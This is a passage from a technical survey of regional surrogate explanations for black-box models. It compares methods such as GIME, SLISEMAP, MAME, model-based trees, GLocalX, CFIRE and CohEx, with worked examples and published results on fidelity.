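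With a single feature, scaling leaves only two possible values, $-1$ and $1$, so there can be at most two regions, the negative and the positive inputs, whatever the budget. These happen to be the right regions for $|x|$, but GIME could not find the right regions for $|x-0.5|$ or the zigzag.

The restriction is less severe with many features, but it can still matter. Analysts often standardise tabular data so that each feature has mean zero, which puts the average input at the origin. GIME then separates inputs by their direction from the average but not by their distance from it. A patient slightly above average on every symptom scale shares a surrogate with one ten times as far above average on every scale, even if $f$ behaves differently for severe cases. An exactly average patient has no direction, and for patients close to the average, a tiny change in one feature can switch the surrogate.

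Adding a feature that equals 1 for every input fixes this. The boundary between two regions then has a constant term, so it no longer has to pass through the origin of the original feature space. Suppose the only real feature is $x$, so each input becomes $(1,x)$, and A and B keep their directions. The boundary $x_1=2x_2$ becomes $x=0.5$, where $|x-0.5|$ has its kink. The inputs 0.3 and 0.6 now get different surrogates, although one is double the other.

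More than two regions also become possible. Directions at about 36, 54 and 73 degrees from the constant feature's axis divide the inputs at $x=1$ and $x=2$, as the zigzag requires. If the surrogates can use the constant feature too, it gives them the constant term that $\theta_k\cdot x$ lacks, and they can fit the zigzag's three lines exactly. But if the constant is much larger than the real features, all inputs point in nearly the same direction, and only a very high concentration can separate them.

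### Results on six datasets

Gao and colleagues tested GIME in 2021 on three text datasets and three tables of numbers. For the text, the black box was BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. It classified movie reviews as positive or negative (Polarity), sentences as subjective or objective (Subjectivity), and newsgroup messages, as in the LIME example. For the tables, the black box was support vector regression, a method that can fit curved relationships. It predicted the fuel economy of cars (AutoMPG), the quality of wines and the crime rates of communities.

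The budget was 20 surrogates for the two larger text datasets, 4 for AutoMPG and 10 for the rest. Each surrogate could use 50 words or 5 numerical features. Gao and colleagues measured generalised fidelity, giving each test input the surrogate with the highest membership. Most rival methods cannot compute memberships, so the researchers tried three simple rules for each and kept the one that worked best on separate validation data, which seems fair.

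The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, where lower is better. "Best other method" is the best result from LIME and MAPLE, each reduced with submodular pick. For the numerical datasets, the comparison also includes MAME, the method from *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*.

| Dataset | Cluster-then-explain | Explain-then-cluster | Best other method | GIME |
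|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 0.349 | 0.307 | 0.318 | 0.271 |
| Subjectivity | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.450 | 0.365 |
| Newsgroups | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| AutoMPG | 0.157 | 0.368 | 0.175 | 0.127 |
| Wine quality | 0.283 | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.236 |
| Communities | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.282 | 0.240 |

GIME had the lowest error on all six. Its error was 12% to 19% lower than that of the better of the two clustering methods on five of them, but only 1.4% lower on Subjectivity, where label agreement rose from 75.9% to 76.8%. Clustering LIME's explanations and averaging them would have explained that classifier almost as well.

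It is hard to know in advance which kind of clustering will work. Cluster-then-explain was clearly better on all three numerical datasets, and on AutoMPG its error was less than half that of explain-then-cluster. Explain-then-cluster was better on the text datasets, Polarity and Subjectivity. One possible reason is that cars with similar specifications tend to get similar predictions, while distances between texts with tens of thousands of possible words are a poor guide to how a classifier treats them. GIME's more practical benefit may be that it did well on both kinds of data.

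GIME starts from the same K-means groups as cluster-then-explain, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the value of joint learning. GIME had a lower error on every dataset, with 0.365 against 0.408 on Subjectivity and 0.127 against 0.157 on AutoMPG. Part of the gain could come from the methods' different rules for assigning test inputs.

These sets have lower error than the alternatives but can still be unfaithful to the model. On the three text datasets, GIME's surrogates gave a different label from BERT at 19% to 23% of the points around the test inputs, even with 10 or 20 surrogates of 50 words each. AutoMPG had only 59 test cars. The results varied by about 0.001 over five repetitions, so little that the repetitions probably used the same test cars. If so, the spread doesn't show how the methods would rank on other cars.

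For AutoMPG, a modest check also supported the surrogates themselves. The number of cylinders had the weakest correlation with the black box's predictions in the two groups whose surrogates gave it hardly any weight. The predictions varied least in the largest group, whose surrogate was the least sensitive to the features overall.

### Neighbours on a map

SLISEMAP also learns surrogates and neighbourhoods together, but it leaves the neighbourhoods free of the original features. Björklund and colleagues give every known input $x_i$ its own surrogate $g_i$ and a position $z_i$ on a two-dimensional map. With $D_{ij}$ as the distance between $z_i$ and $z_j$, the weight of input $j$ in the neighbourhood of input $i$ is

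$$W_{ij}=\frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_{k}e^{-D_{ik}}}$$

If there are only three inputs, at distances of 0, 1 and 3 from $z_i$, their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. SLISEMAP then chooses the positions and the surrogates to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}W_{ij}\,\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)+\sum_i\Omega(g_i)$$

where $\Omega$ is a Lasso penalty. Each surrogate has to fit the inputs near it on the map, and an input can lower the total by moving to a place where the surrogates suit it. Inputs that share a surrogate end up together even if their features are quite different.

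Without a further constraint, the inputs could move so far apart that each surrogate only had to fit one input. Björklund and colleagues prevent this by fixing the radius of the map, the typical distance of an input from the map's centre. A very small radius puts all the inputs in one neighbourhood, so every surrogate is nearly the global one. Surrogates fit only a single input when the radius is very large. Values between 3 and 4 worked well on all their datasets, and the default is 3.5. The radius therefore plays a similar role to $K$ in GIME, although it doesn't fix the number of groups.

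The algorithm first projects the data onto two dimensions with principal component analysis and fits the surrogates to that projection. It then alternates between adjusting all positions and surrogates gradually by following the gradient and taking an "escape" step, which moves each input directly to the neighbourhood whose surrogates suit it best, however far away. The escape step helps because a gradual route might pass through neighbourhoods where the loss is higher.

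On 99 random inputs to the $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ function, the starting projection showed no distinct clusters. SLISEMAP separated the inputs into three tight clusters according to which feature was largest, and the irrelevant fourth feature had no influence. In a harder test, the black box was a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s. The map showed roughly four clusters. The surrogates in one cluster relied mainly on the lower curve of the 3, while those in another relied on the contrast between the centre of the image and the area just below it.

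A reader cannot assign a new input to one of these clusters from its features alone. The input's position depends on which surrogates match its output, so SLISEMAP needs $f(x)$ to place it. Sometimes an analyst can work out a description of a cluster afterwards. In the Boston housing data, the amount of industry had a weak positive effect on prices in most clusters but a strong negative effect in one. Björklund and colleagues found that the inputs in that cluster had more industry than the rest of the data. But the objective does not encourage clusters to have such simple descriptions.

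SLISEMAP also produces one surrogate per input, so a reader still has to cluster them or select among them, as ExplainReduce does. The number of losses in the objective grows with the square of the number of inputs, from one million for 1,000 inputs to 100 million for 10,000. Björklund and colleagues suggest building the map from a sample, then adding the remaining inputs one by one.

SLIPMAP, a 2024 variant, deals with both problems by fixing the number of surrogates at $p$. According to Seppäläinen and colleagues, $p$ is usually much smaller than the number of inputs, and each known input maps to one of the $p$ surrogates. With 1,000 inputs and 50 surrogates, SLIPMAP computes 50,000 losses instead of a million. The University of Helsinki, where the group works, describes SLIPMAP in an announcement as considerably faster, better with noisy data and usable as a predictive model. To predict,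 it has to choose a surrogate without knowing the output, which SLISEMAP's procedure for new inputs can't do. However, a position on the map is still not a statement about features, and $p$ can be well above the handful of surrogates that a person is willing to read.

### Gates and activation patterns in newer work

GIME closely resembles a mixture of experts, an older design in which several models (the experts) each handle part of a problem and another model (the gate) computes each expert's weight from $x$. GIME's memberships act as the gate. Many mixtures add up the experts' weighted outputs, whereas GIME adds up their weighted losses, and this difference is important for explanation. Suppose $f(x)=0.5$ and two surrogates with equal weight return 0 and 1. Their combined output is correct, but their average squared error is 0.25. GIME's objective rightly penalises this pair, because a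 reader who picks either surrogate gets the wrong answer.

Another drawback of mixtures with soft weights is that a prediction may depend on several experts at once. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) addresses this for black boxes that recommend medical treatments. Its training penalises spreading weight over many experts and also forces the gate to assign each synthetic training sample to a single one. This forced choice changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The training therefore uses the straight-through estimator, an approximation that computes the output from the forced choice but updates the gate with the gradient of the soft weights. For a new patient, the gate uses baseline data to pick an expert, whose coefficients give the treatment rule. The gate is a real assignment rule because it doesn't need $f(x)$, but a user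 has to run the gating network to apply it, whereas GIME's directions are short enough to read.

The experts can be of different kinds. In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) use one probabilistic gate to combine decision trees, linear classifiers and quadratic discriminant analysis, which draws curved boundaries. They report accuracy competitive with random forests and with mixtures made only of trees. Their model predicts true labels instead of imitating a black box, so these results don't measure fidelity. But the same design could be trained on the outputs of $f$, and it would help where a linear classifier suits one region and a tree suits another.

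*REALM* (2026) challenges the idea of learning regions from the inputs at all. It builds linear surrogates for neural networks and argues that the partition should not come solely from the inputs, through joint optimisation with the experts. Instead, it bases the regions on the network's activation patterns, that is, on which of its internal units are active. The reason this can work is easy to see in a small network. Many networks consist of units that return zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, and as long as the same units stay active, such a network is exactly linear. Two of these units are enough to compute $|x|$:

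$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

One unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones, so the activation pattern gives the correct regions without a search or any dependence on a K-means start. But 20 units can have up to about a million patterns, which a method has to merge into a few regions before anyone can read them. Reading the patterns also requires access to the network's activations, so this approach doesn't work for a black box that users can only query.

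*REALM* also describes two earlier attempts to make mixtures readable. In IME, both the experts and the rule that assigns inputs to them are interpretable. "Route, interpret, repeat" splits a black box step by step into interpretable models, each covering the samples it can explain.

*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) does without a fixed set of regions. It transforms the inputs and fits one global surrogate to the transformed data. The transformation acts as a linear one on any single input, although it is not linear overall. In simplified notation, let it multiply $x$ by a matrix $A(x)$ that depends on the input. A surrogate with weights $w$ then returns

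$$w\cdot A(x)\,x=\bigl(A(x)^{\top}w\bigr)\cdot x$$

The expression in brackets is a set of coefficients for the original features, so the global surrogate contains a local linear explanation for every input. For $|x|$, the transformation could multiply $x$ by its sign, and a single weight of 1 would then reproduce the function exactly. Instead of learning $K$ surrogates, the reader has to understand the transformation, which may contain much of the complexity of $f$.

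In *MoRE-LLM* (2025), the gate chooses between a set of readable rules and the black box itself. Training adjusts the gate and the black box together so that the rules handle as many predictions as possible while accuracy stays close to the original model's. Inputs that the rules can't handle well go to the black box and get no explanation, much like the patients outside every ball in Li and colleagues' method. Because training also changes the black box, this approach suits someone who is still building the model, but not an outsider explaining a finished one.

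## Describing regions by rules and trees

A gating network can match each input with a suitable surrogate, but only a computer can run the network. Someone working from a printed list of surrogates needs a description, in words or a few numbers, of where each one applies.

### What makes a region usable

A region is usable if a person can tell from $x$ alone whether an input belongs to it. Its description has to be short because the person also has to read the surrogates. Few inputs should lack a surrogate or fall in more than one region.

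*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar requirements for groups of inputs that share an explanation. The groups should be few and should not overlap, and repeated runs on the same data should produce the same groups. Each group's explanation should depend only on how $f$ behaves inside that group.

Suppose a lender's black box uses one linear formula for applicants under 40 and another for everyone else. The table shows four applicants, with incomes in thousands.

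| Applicant | Age | Income | Distance from (30, 40) | Income divided by age | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 20.6 | 0.80 | under 40 |
| B | 35 | 60 | 20.6 | 1.71 | under 40 |
| C | 45 | 20 | 25.0 | 0.44 | 40 and over |
| D | 60 | 60 | 36.1 | 1.00 | 40 and over |

A ball of radius 21 centred on age 30 and income 40 contains A and B and excludes C and D. But it also contains a 42-year-old with an income of 40, and it excludes a 30-year-old with an income of 70. Checking whether an applicant is inside the ball requires calculating their distance from its centre.

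Two directions, as in GIME, do worse here. Their boundary is a line through the origin, which amounts to a cut-off on income divided by age. No cut-off works, because D's ratio lies between those of A and B. Adding a constant feature would fix this. The rule "age below 40" is exact and easy to check.

### Merging explanations into a tree

MAME, one of the methods that Gao and colleagues compared with GIME, produces summaries of every size at once. It starts with a LIME surrogate for each input and gradually makes the surrogates more alike. In simplified notation, *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* gives the objective as

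$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\bigl[\ell_i(\theta_i)+\alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\bigr]+\beta\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2$$

Here $\theta_i$ contains the coefficients of surrogate $i$, and $\ell_i$ is its weighted squared loss around input $i$. The $\alpha_i$ term is the Lasso penalty. The last term penalises differences between surrogates, and the user sets a weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair that should be similar. With $\beta=0$, every input keeps its own LIME surrogate. As $\beta$ rises, linked surrogates become more similar and merge, until all inputs share one surrogate.

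For example, suppose three surrogates have one coefficient each, 1, 1.2 and 3, and moving a coefficient by $d$ adds $d^2$ to the loss. Links of weight 1 join the first surrogate to the second and the second to the third. At $\beta=0.4$, the first two coefficients meet at 1.2. At about $\beta=2.53$, all three meet at their average, 1.73. MAME then refits a surrogate to each group without the last term, so the group of two gets 1.1, the average of its original coefficients.

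The merges form a tree, with single inputs as leaves and the global surrogate at the root. The paper proves that linked surrogates never move further apart as $\beta$ grows, so merged inputs stay together. To save time, MAME raises $\beta$ by 1% at a time and takes only one round of optimisation steps at each value, starting from the previous solution.

A reader with a budget of four uses the level with four groups. The algorithm does not identify the best level. In a case study on oil pumps, an engineer already knew of four groups of manufacturers and so chose the level with four groups. Without such knowledge, a user could compare the fidelity of successive levels and stop before a merge that reduces it sharply.

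Which inputs MAME links deserves more attention than which level is used. In the experiments on public datasets, MAME sorted the inputs by $f(x)$ and linked each one only to its neighbours in that order. Only linked inputs can merge, so every group at every level covers an unbroken range of outputs. For $|x|$, the inputs $-0.8$ and $0.8$ have the same output and end up together, although one needs the line $-x$ and the other the line $x$. A person would also need $f(x)$ to tell which range a new input belongs to. MAME's nearest-neighbour rule for new inputs avoids this but requires the training data. The paper mentions linking inputs with similar features instead, but does not test this.

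The researchers tested MAME on five datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. They measured how well a surrogate predicts the change in $f$ when an input moves from a fixed baseline to its actual value. MAME had the lowest error, or tied for it, in seven of the ten cases. In the most informative comparison, with a version that fits LIME surrogates first and then merges them without regard to $f$, MAME's error was 2% lower for random forests and 8% lower for neural networks. Both figures average over all levels of the tree, including those with hundreds of groups, so they don't show how good a summary with four groups is.

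### Trees with a surrogate in each leaf

MAME forms groups and leaves the reader without a description of them. A decision tree starts from the description. It divides the inputs by tests such as "age below 40", and each input reaches exactly one leaf, so there are no gaps or overlaps. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compare four algorithms that put a linear surrogate in each leaf. All four follow the same steps:

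1. Fit a linear surrogate to the outputs of $f$ on all inputs in the current group.
2. Find the best test for dividing the group in two.
3. Divide the group and repeat the steps in each part, until a stopping rule applies.

One of them, SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models), tries every feature $j$ and every threshold $t$. It fits a surrogate on each side and keeps the test with the smallest total error:

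$$\min_{j,t}\Bigl[\min_{\theta}\sum_{x:\,x_j\le t}\bigl(f(x)-g_\theta(x)\bigr)^2+\min_{\theta'}\sum_{x:\,x_j>t}\bigl(f(x)-g_{\theta'}(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The criterion measures only the error left by the leaf surrogates, so the type of surrogate largely determines the depth of the tree. For $|x|$, a split at zero removes all the error if the leaves contain lines, but none if they contain constants, because the average output is 0.5 on both sides. A tree with ten equally wide constant leaves still has a mean squared error of 0.0033. It uses ten constants and nine thresholds, while the exact tree uses two slopes, two intercepts and one threshold.

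Linear leaves are not always easier to read. With 20 features, each leaf has up to 21 coefficients, so a few more splits with shorter surrogates may be preferable. SLIM can shorten its leaf surrogates by fitting them with a Lasso penalty. Herbinger and colleagues also stop splitting when the best split would reduce a group's error by less than a fraction $\gamma$. A split that lowers the error from 100 to 88 is made with $\gamma=0.1$ but not with $\gamma=0.15$.

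Herbinger and colleagues want the splits to capture interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. They assume that if the leaves fit the separate effects of the features well, any remaining error must come from interactions. But straight lines don't always fit those effects well. The function $|x|$ has one feature, so it has no interactions, yet a tree with linear leaves splits it. Because a curve or a kink can also cause a split, a reader should check for one before concluding that two features interact.

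Trying every threshold also favours features with many values. A feature with 500 distinct values has 499 possible thresholds and a yes/no feature has only one, so the first is more likely to produce a good split by chance. The other three algorithms, MOB, CTree and GUIDE, choose the feature with a statistical test before looking for a threshold. MOB checks whether the fitted coefficients suit all values of a feature equally well. For $|x|$, the flat line fails this check because its slope is too high for negative inputs and too low for positive ones. According to research cited by Herbinger and colleagues, MOB is better at detecting abrupt changes like this one and CTree at detecting gradual ones. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) applies SLIM, MOB and CTree to the predictions of random forests in the same way.

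Small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. To measure this, Herbinger and colleagues train two trees on slightly different data and calculate the share of input pairs on which they agree. The trees agree on a pair if both put the two inputs in the same leaf or both separate them. If one tree groups four inputs as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and the other as {1, 2, 3} and {4}, they agree on three of the six pairs, or 50%. Two trees can have the same fidelity but agree on a low share of pairs, in which case their exact thresholds are not very meaningful.

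### Merging local rules with GLocalX

A rule such as "if age is at least 40, deny the loan" combines a region with a constant surrogate, as Anchors does. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start with one local rule per input and merge them step by step:

1. For every two sets of rules, calculate their similarity, which is the number of inputs that both sets cover divided by the number that at least one covers.
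2. Take the most similar pair and merge it, using a random batch of 128 inputs to find where the rules agree and conflict.
3. Keep the result if it has an equal or better score on a criterion that rewards fidelity and short rules. Otherwise, try the next pair.
4. When no merge passes, stop and discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

If two rules predict the same label, GLocalX merges them into one rule that covers both. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become "deny anyone aged 40 or over". If there is a gap between the rules' age ranges, the merged rule covers that too, so ages 20–30 and 50–60 become 20–60, although neither original rule applied to a 40-year-old.

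If two rules cover the same input but predict different labels, GLocalX keeps the more faithful rule unchanged and narrows the other. Suppose the more faithful rule is "if age is at least 25 and amount is at least 10,000, deny", and the less faithful one is "if age is at least 20 and amount is at least 8,000, accept". In Setzu and colleagues' worked example, the method subtracts the ranges one feature at a time, so the less faithful rule would then apply only to ages 20 to 25 and amounts from 8,000 to 10,000. This removes the conflict, but the narrowed rule also stops covering some inputs that were never in conflict. For example, a 30-year-old who wants 9,000 met only the less faithful rule before and now meets neither.

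The final rules can therefore leave some inputs uncovered and cover others twice. GLocalX gives uncovered inputs the majority label and uses the most accurate rule when rules conflict. A reader has to know both conventions, and the accuracy of every rule, to predict $f$.

Setzu and colleagues tested the method on census records (Adult), reoffending risk (COMPAS), German credit applications and Italian tax fraud. They trained the black boxes on one part of the data, built the rules from a second and measured label agreement on a third. The table shows four of the eight cases, with the reported number of rules in brackets.

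| Black box | GLocalX | Tree of depth 4 | Full tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 91.2% (5) | 90.8% (28) | 91.7% (1,068) | 88.0% (6,838) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 88.6% (30) | 90.6% (452) | 65.8% (1,515) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 83.6% (28) | 85.3% (976) | 79.4% (2,013) |
| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 79.6% (28) | 83.0% (76) | 76.6% (210) |

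Merging clearly helps, since GLocalX agreed with the black box more often than the full collection of local rules did, with a tiny fraction of the rules. GLocalX and the shallow tree were much closer, and each had higher fidelity in four of the eight cases. GLocalX appears to use far fewer rules than the tree, but the tree's counts of 24 to 30 may include inner nodes as well as leaves, because a binary tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves.

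The rule count can also make GLocalX look better than it is. Three of the six rules in its published COMPAS example apply only to people whom another rule with the same prediction already covers. These three add no coverage and can matter only when rules conflict. Conflicts do occur, because one rule covers men under 45 with at least four earlier offences and another, which predicts the opposite label, covers everyone whose past time in prison is below 8.

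For someone with the data and access to $f$, a shallow tree is therefore a strong, simpler alternative. GLocalX is more useful when the local rules are available but the data are not. When Setzu and colleagues ran it on artificial data drawn from an estimated feature distribution, its fidelity fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

### Building boxes from important features with CFIRE

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, use local explanations only to find out which features matter together, and then build new rules from the data. For each label that $f$ can return, CFIRE works as follows:

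1. Explain every input with that label, and list the features that account for more than 1% of the total importance.
2. Find the combinations of features that appear together in at least 1% of these lists.
3. For each combination, draw the smallest box around the inputs that have those features in their lists. If the box also contains inputs with other labels, divide it with a small decision tree.
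4. Choose boxes greedily until they cover the inputs with that label, as in the set cover problem.

The second step is frequent itemset mining, which finds groups of items that often occur together. Every subset of a frequent combination is also frequent, so the number of combinations can become very large. CFIRE therefore keeps only closed combinations, those for which adding any other feature would lose some of the supporting inputs. If age, income and debt are important together for three people, and job is important for the same three, CFIRE drops the combination without job. In an example with six lists and five features, this reduces 19 combinations to seven.

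The boxes have limits on every side, so they don't extend beyond the data. This is prudent, but it leaves gaps, and boxes for different classes can also overlap. For a network that predicts whether people will donate blood, CFIRE's rule for "no" was a total donation between 250 and 4,250. Its rule for "yes" was a total between 1,250 and 8,500 and a last donation one to four months ago. Someone who has donated 2,000 and last gave three months ago meets both rules, while someone who has donated 5,000 and last gave ten months ago meets neither.

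Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, because the reasons for a prediction can differ between equally accurate networks. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, choosing Anchors rules greedily, once with the same number of boxes as CFIRE and once with no limit. The table shows the average F1 score, which falls when rules are wrong or miss inputs, with the average number of boxes in brackets.

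| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, same number | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC loans, 2 labels | 0.86 (14.0) | 0.56 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Wine, 3 labels | 0.66 (4.3) | 0.50 (4.3) | 0.87 (10.4) |
| Beans, 7 labels | 0.91 (34.5) | 0.80 (34.5) | 0.87 (64.0) |

With equal budgets, CFIRE had the higher average on 13 of the 14 datasets. It also produced at least one rule for every label, with better-than-chance precision overall, for all but 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed to do this for 564 networks at the same budget. This standard is easy to meet, though, because a label can have a rule that misses most of its inputs. On the wine data, the rules had a precision of 0.85 but an F1 score of only 0.66, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that coverage needs to improve with more than two labels.

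The choice of local explanation method affects the result too. CFIRE runs with LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based method Integrated Gradients, and keeps the rules that are most accurate on the known inputs. On the wine data, the F1 score was 0.70 with LIME and 0.40 with Integrated Gradients. Two sets of rules for the same network can also use different features.

### Groups with an average explanation

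Other methods group the inputs and then report each feature's average importance in each group. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) measure a feature's importance by training a new model without it and recording how much the error on each input rises. Their method, R-LOCO, clusters inputs by these increases across all features. Inputs for which the same features matter end up in the same group, even if their feature values are quite different.

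In one test, the output is $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative or zero and $x_3+x_4$ when it is positive. All features are drawn independently and uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. Excluding $x_6$, R-LOCO identified 97% of the features that were active for each input. Clustering the inputs by their feature values lowered this to 89%, and LIME identified 53%. On a harder function with products of features, R-LOCO identified 67% of the active features.

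Amoukou and Brunel assign a new input to the group whose members have the smallest total distance from it. If two groups tie, the input is undecidable and goes into a separate set. Exact ties hardly ever happen with continuous features, so this set will usually be empty, and inputs very close to a boundary still get a definite group. Using totals also favours small groups. Ten members at a distance of 1 add up to 10, while two members at a distance of 4 add up to 8, so the input joins the smaller group even though its members are further away. Using average distances would avoid this, and requiring a minimum margin between groups would set aside inputs near a boundary.

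Amoukou and Brunel also trained a decision tree to predict the groups, because a list of a group's members does not describe the group. The tree's first split was on the sign of $x_6$, which is the correct boundary. A tree could also describe the groups that ExplainReduce gets from best-fit assignment, provided someone checks how much fidelity drops when the tree puts an input in the wrong group.

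However, the average importances cannot predict $f$. In the group where the output is $x_1+x_2$, the importances of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_6$ are all one third, and the others are zero. The output is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.5 and $-1$ when both are $-0.5$, but the explanation is the same. The list of importances is therefore not a surrogate and has no fidelity in the sense of matching outputs. Losing the signs can also make the groups less accurate. Amoukou and Brunel show that their method cannot separate the two halves of a function that returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is zero or positive and $-x_2$ otherwise, unless they add signed differences to the lists.

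Meng and colleagues' method, CohEx, averages existing local attributions such as those from LIME or SHAP. It places a centre for each group, assigns every input to the nearest centre and recomputes the attributions using only the group's own inputs as background data. It then moves to a better set of centres and repeats these steps. Without the recomputation, the behaviour of $f$ outside the group would influence the group's explanation.

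Meng and colleagues compared four groups from CohEx with four from a tree-based method on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. Attributions varied much less around the group averages with CohEx (0.32 against 1.16). A group's explanation also changed less with CohEx when they changed $f$ at random outside the group (0.50 against 2.53). But repeated runs of CohEx produced rather different groups, with an agreement score of 44%, while the tree gave identical groups each time. A reader who relies on the descriptions of the groups may reasonably prefer the tree.

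Part of CohEx's advantage may also come from how SHAP attributions are calculated. The attributions for an input add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output on the background data. When the background is a group of similar inputs, these differences are usually smaller, so the attributions tend to vary less. Averaged over the whole group, the attributions add up to zero whatever $f$ is, so they can't be used to predict it. By contrast, averaging LIME's linear surrogates, including their constant terms, gives another linear surrogate. This can be tested against $f$, though it may fit badly, as the zigzag example showed.

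### A diagonal boundary

Rules and ordinary trees test one feature at a time, so their regions have edges parallel to the axes. These edges can only approximate a diagonal boundary, such as the one for $f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here the surrogate $x_1$ is exact on one side of the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, and the surrogate $x_2$ is exact on the other.

Divide the square into $m$ vertical strips of equal width. In each strip, use the surrogate $x_1$ below the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, and $x_2$ above it. The rule is then wrong in two small triangles per strip, with sides of $1/(2m)$, and the share of inputs with the wrong surrogate is

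$$2m\cdot\frac12\left(\frac1{2m}\right)^2=\frac1{4m}$$

With one strip, the tree assigns the wrong surrogate to 25% of inputs. The error falls to 5% with five strips and 1% with 25. Each strip needs two leaves, so a tree with 1% error has 50 leaves, although the summary contains only two surrogates. If the boundary depended on three features, steps of the same width would require $25\times25=625$ columns.

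The error from using the wrong surrogate depends on how $f$ changes at the boundary. Near the diagonal, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal, so picking the wrong one adds little error. The mean absolute error is $1/(24m^2)$, which is 0.042 for one strip and 0.0017 for five. If $f$ instead returns 1 when $x_1$ is larger and 0 otherwise, and the surrogates are those two constants, every wrong choice produces an error of 1. The error rate is then the full $1/(4m)$, so halving it takes twice as many strips.

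An oblique split, which tests a weighted sum of features, handles both cases with the single condition $x_1-x_2>0$. GIME's directions can produce the same boundary because that boundary passes through the origin. Meng and colleagues suggest rules or hyperplanes, the general form of an oblique split, as possible ways to make their groups more meaningful.

Oblique splits can fit better than ordinary ones, and how much harder they are to read depends on the features. "Income is higher than spending" is an oblique condition that anyone can check, while a weighted sum of age, income and ten other features requires a calculator and gives little idea of who belongs to the region. Limiting each split to two features is a reasonable compromise, as is adding a meaningful difference or ratio to the data so that an ordinary tree can split on it. For a continuous function like the maximum, neither may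 be necessary, because a few steps already make the error very small.

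## Fidelity on unseen inputs and the number of surrogates

Any description of the regions will assign some new inputs to the wrong surrogate. The loss on unseen inputs therefore depends on how well the chosen surrogates fit and on how much the wrong assignments add to the loss. Using more surrogates usually improves the fit but can increase the loss from wrong assignments.

### Two parts of the loss

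Let $S$ be the chosen set, $\ell_i(x)$ the loss of surrogate $i$ on the input $x$, and $k(x)$ the surrogate that the assignment rule picks. Then

$$\ell_{k(x)}(x)=\min_{i\in S}\ell_i(x)+\Bigl[\ell_{k(x)}(x)-\min_{i\in S}\ell_i(x)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the best-fit loss. The term in brackets can be called the assignment loss, which is zero when the rule picks the best surrogate and positive when it picks a worse one. Averaging over new inputs splits generalised fidelity, measured as a loss, into the same two parts. A researcher who can query $f$ on held-out inputs can compute the two parts separately.

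When the lines $-x$ and $x$ are the surrogates for $|x|$, the best-fit loss is zero, so any loss comes from assigning an input to the wrong line. The wrong line is off by $2|x|$, so the squared error is $4x^2$, which grows from 0.01 at $x=0.05$ to 1 at $x=0.5$ and 4 at $x=1$.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and the rule switches lines at 0.1 instead of zero. It gives the wrong line to the 5% of inputs between 0 and 0.1, and the average loss is

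$$\frac12\int_0^{0.1}(2x)^2\,dx\approx0.0007$$

A rule that gets a random 5% of inputs wrong has an average loss of $0.05\times\frac43\approx0.067$, a hundred times as much. The share of wrong assignments is therefore a poor guide to the loss they cause. If the rule switches at 0.5, the average loss is $1/12$, the same as for the flat line. Choosing a surrogate by coin toss for each input gives an average loss of $2/3$, eight times that of the flat line, even though both surrogates are exact in their own regions.

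### Why more surrogates can make things worse

Adding a surrogate never raises the best-fit loss on known or new inputs. So if adding surrogates from a pool raises the loss on new inputs, the whole increase comes from the assignment loss.

An extreme case shows how the best-fit loss can fall while the assignment loss rises. Suppose the surrogates are unrelated to $f$, and each one's loss on each input is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The lowest of $K$ such losses averages $1/(K+1)$, but no rule that chooses a surrogate from $x$ alone can average below 0.5.

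| Surrogates | Best-fit loss | Assignment loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Judging by best-fit loss, 20 surrogates explain $f$ about ten times as well as one. In fact, they explain nothing.

A milder version of this problem occurs when a real surrogate matches $f$ at a point by accident. At $x=0.5$, the flat line at 0.5 equals $|x|$, so it ties with the line $x$. If the black box is slightly irregular there, the flat line may fit better. A rule that copies the choice made for the nearest known input then uses the flat line for a new input at 0.6, where it is off by 0.1. With more surrogates, accidental matches become more common, and the best-fit choices become a less reliable guide to nearby inputs.

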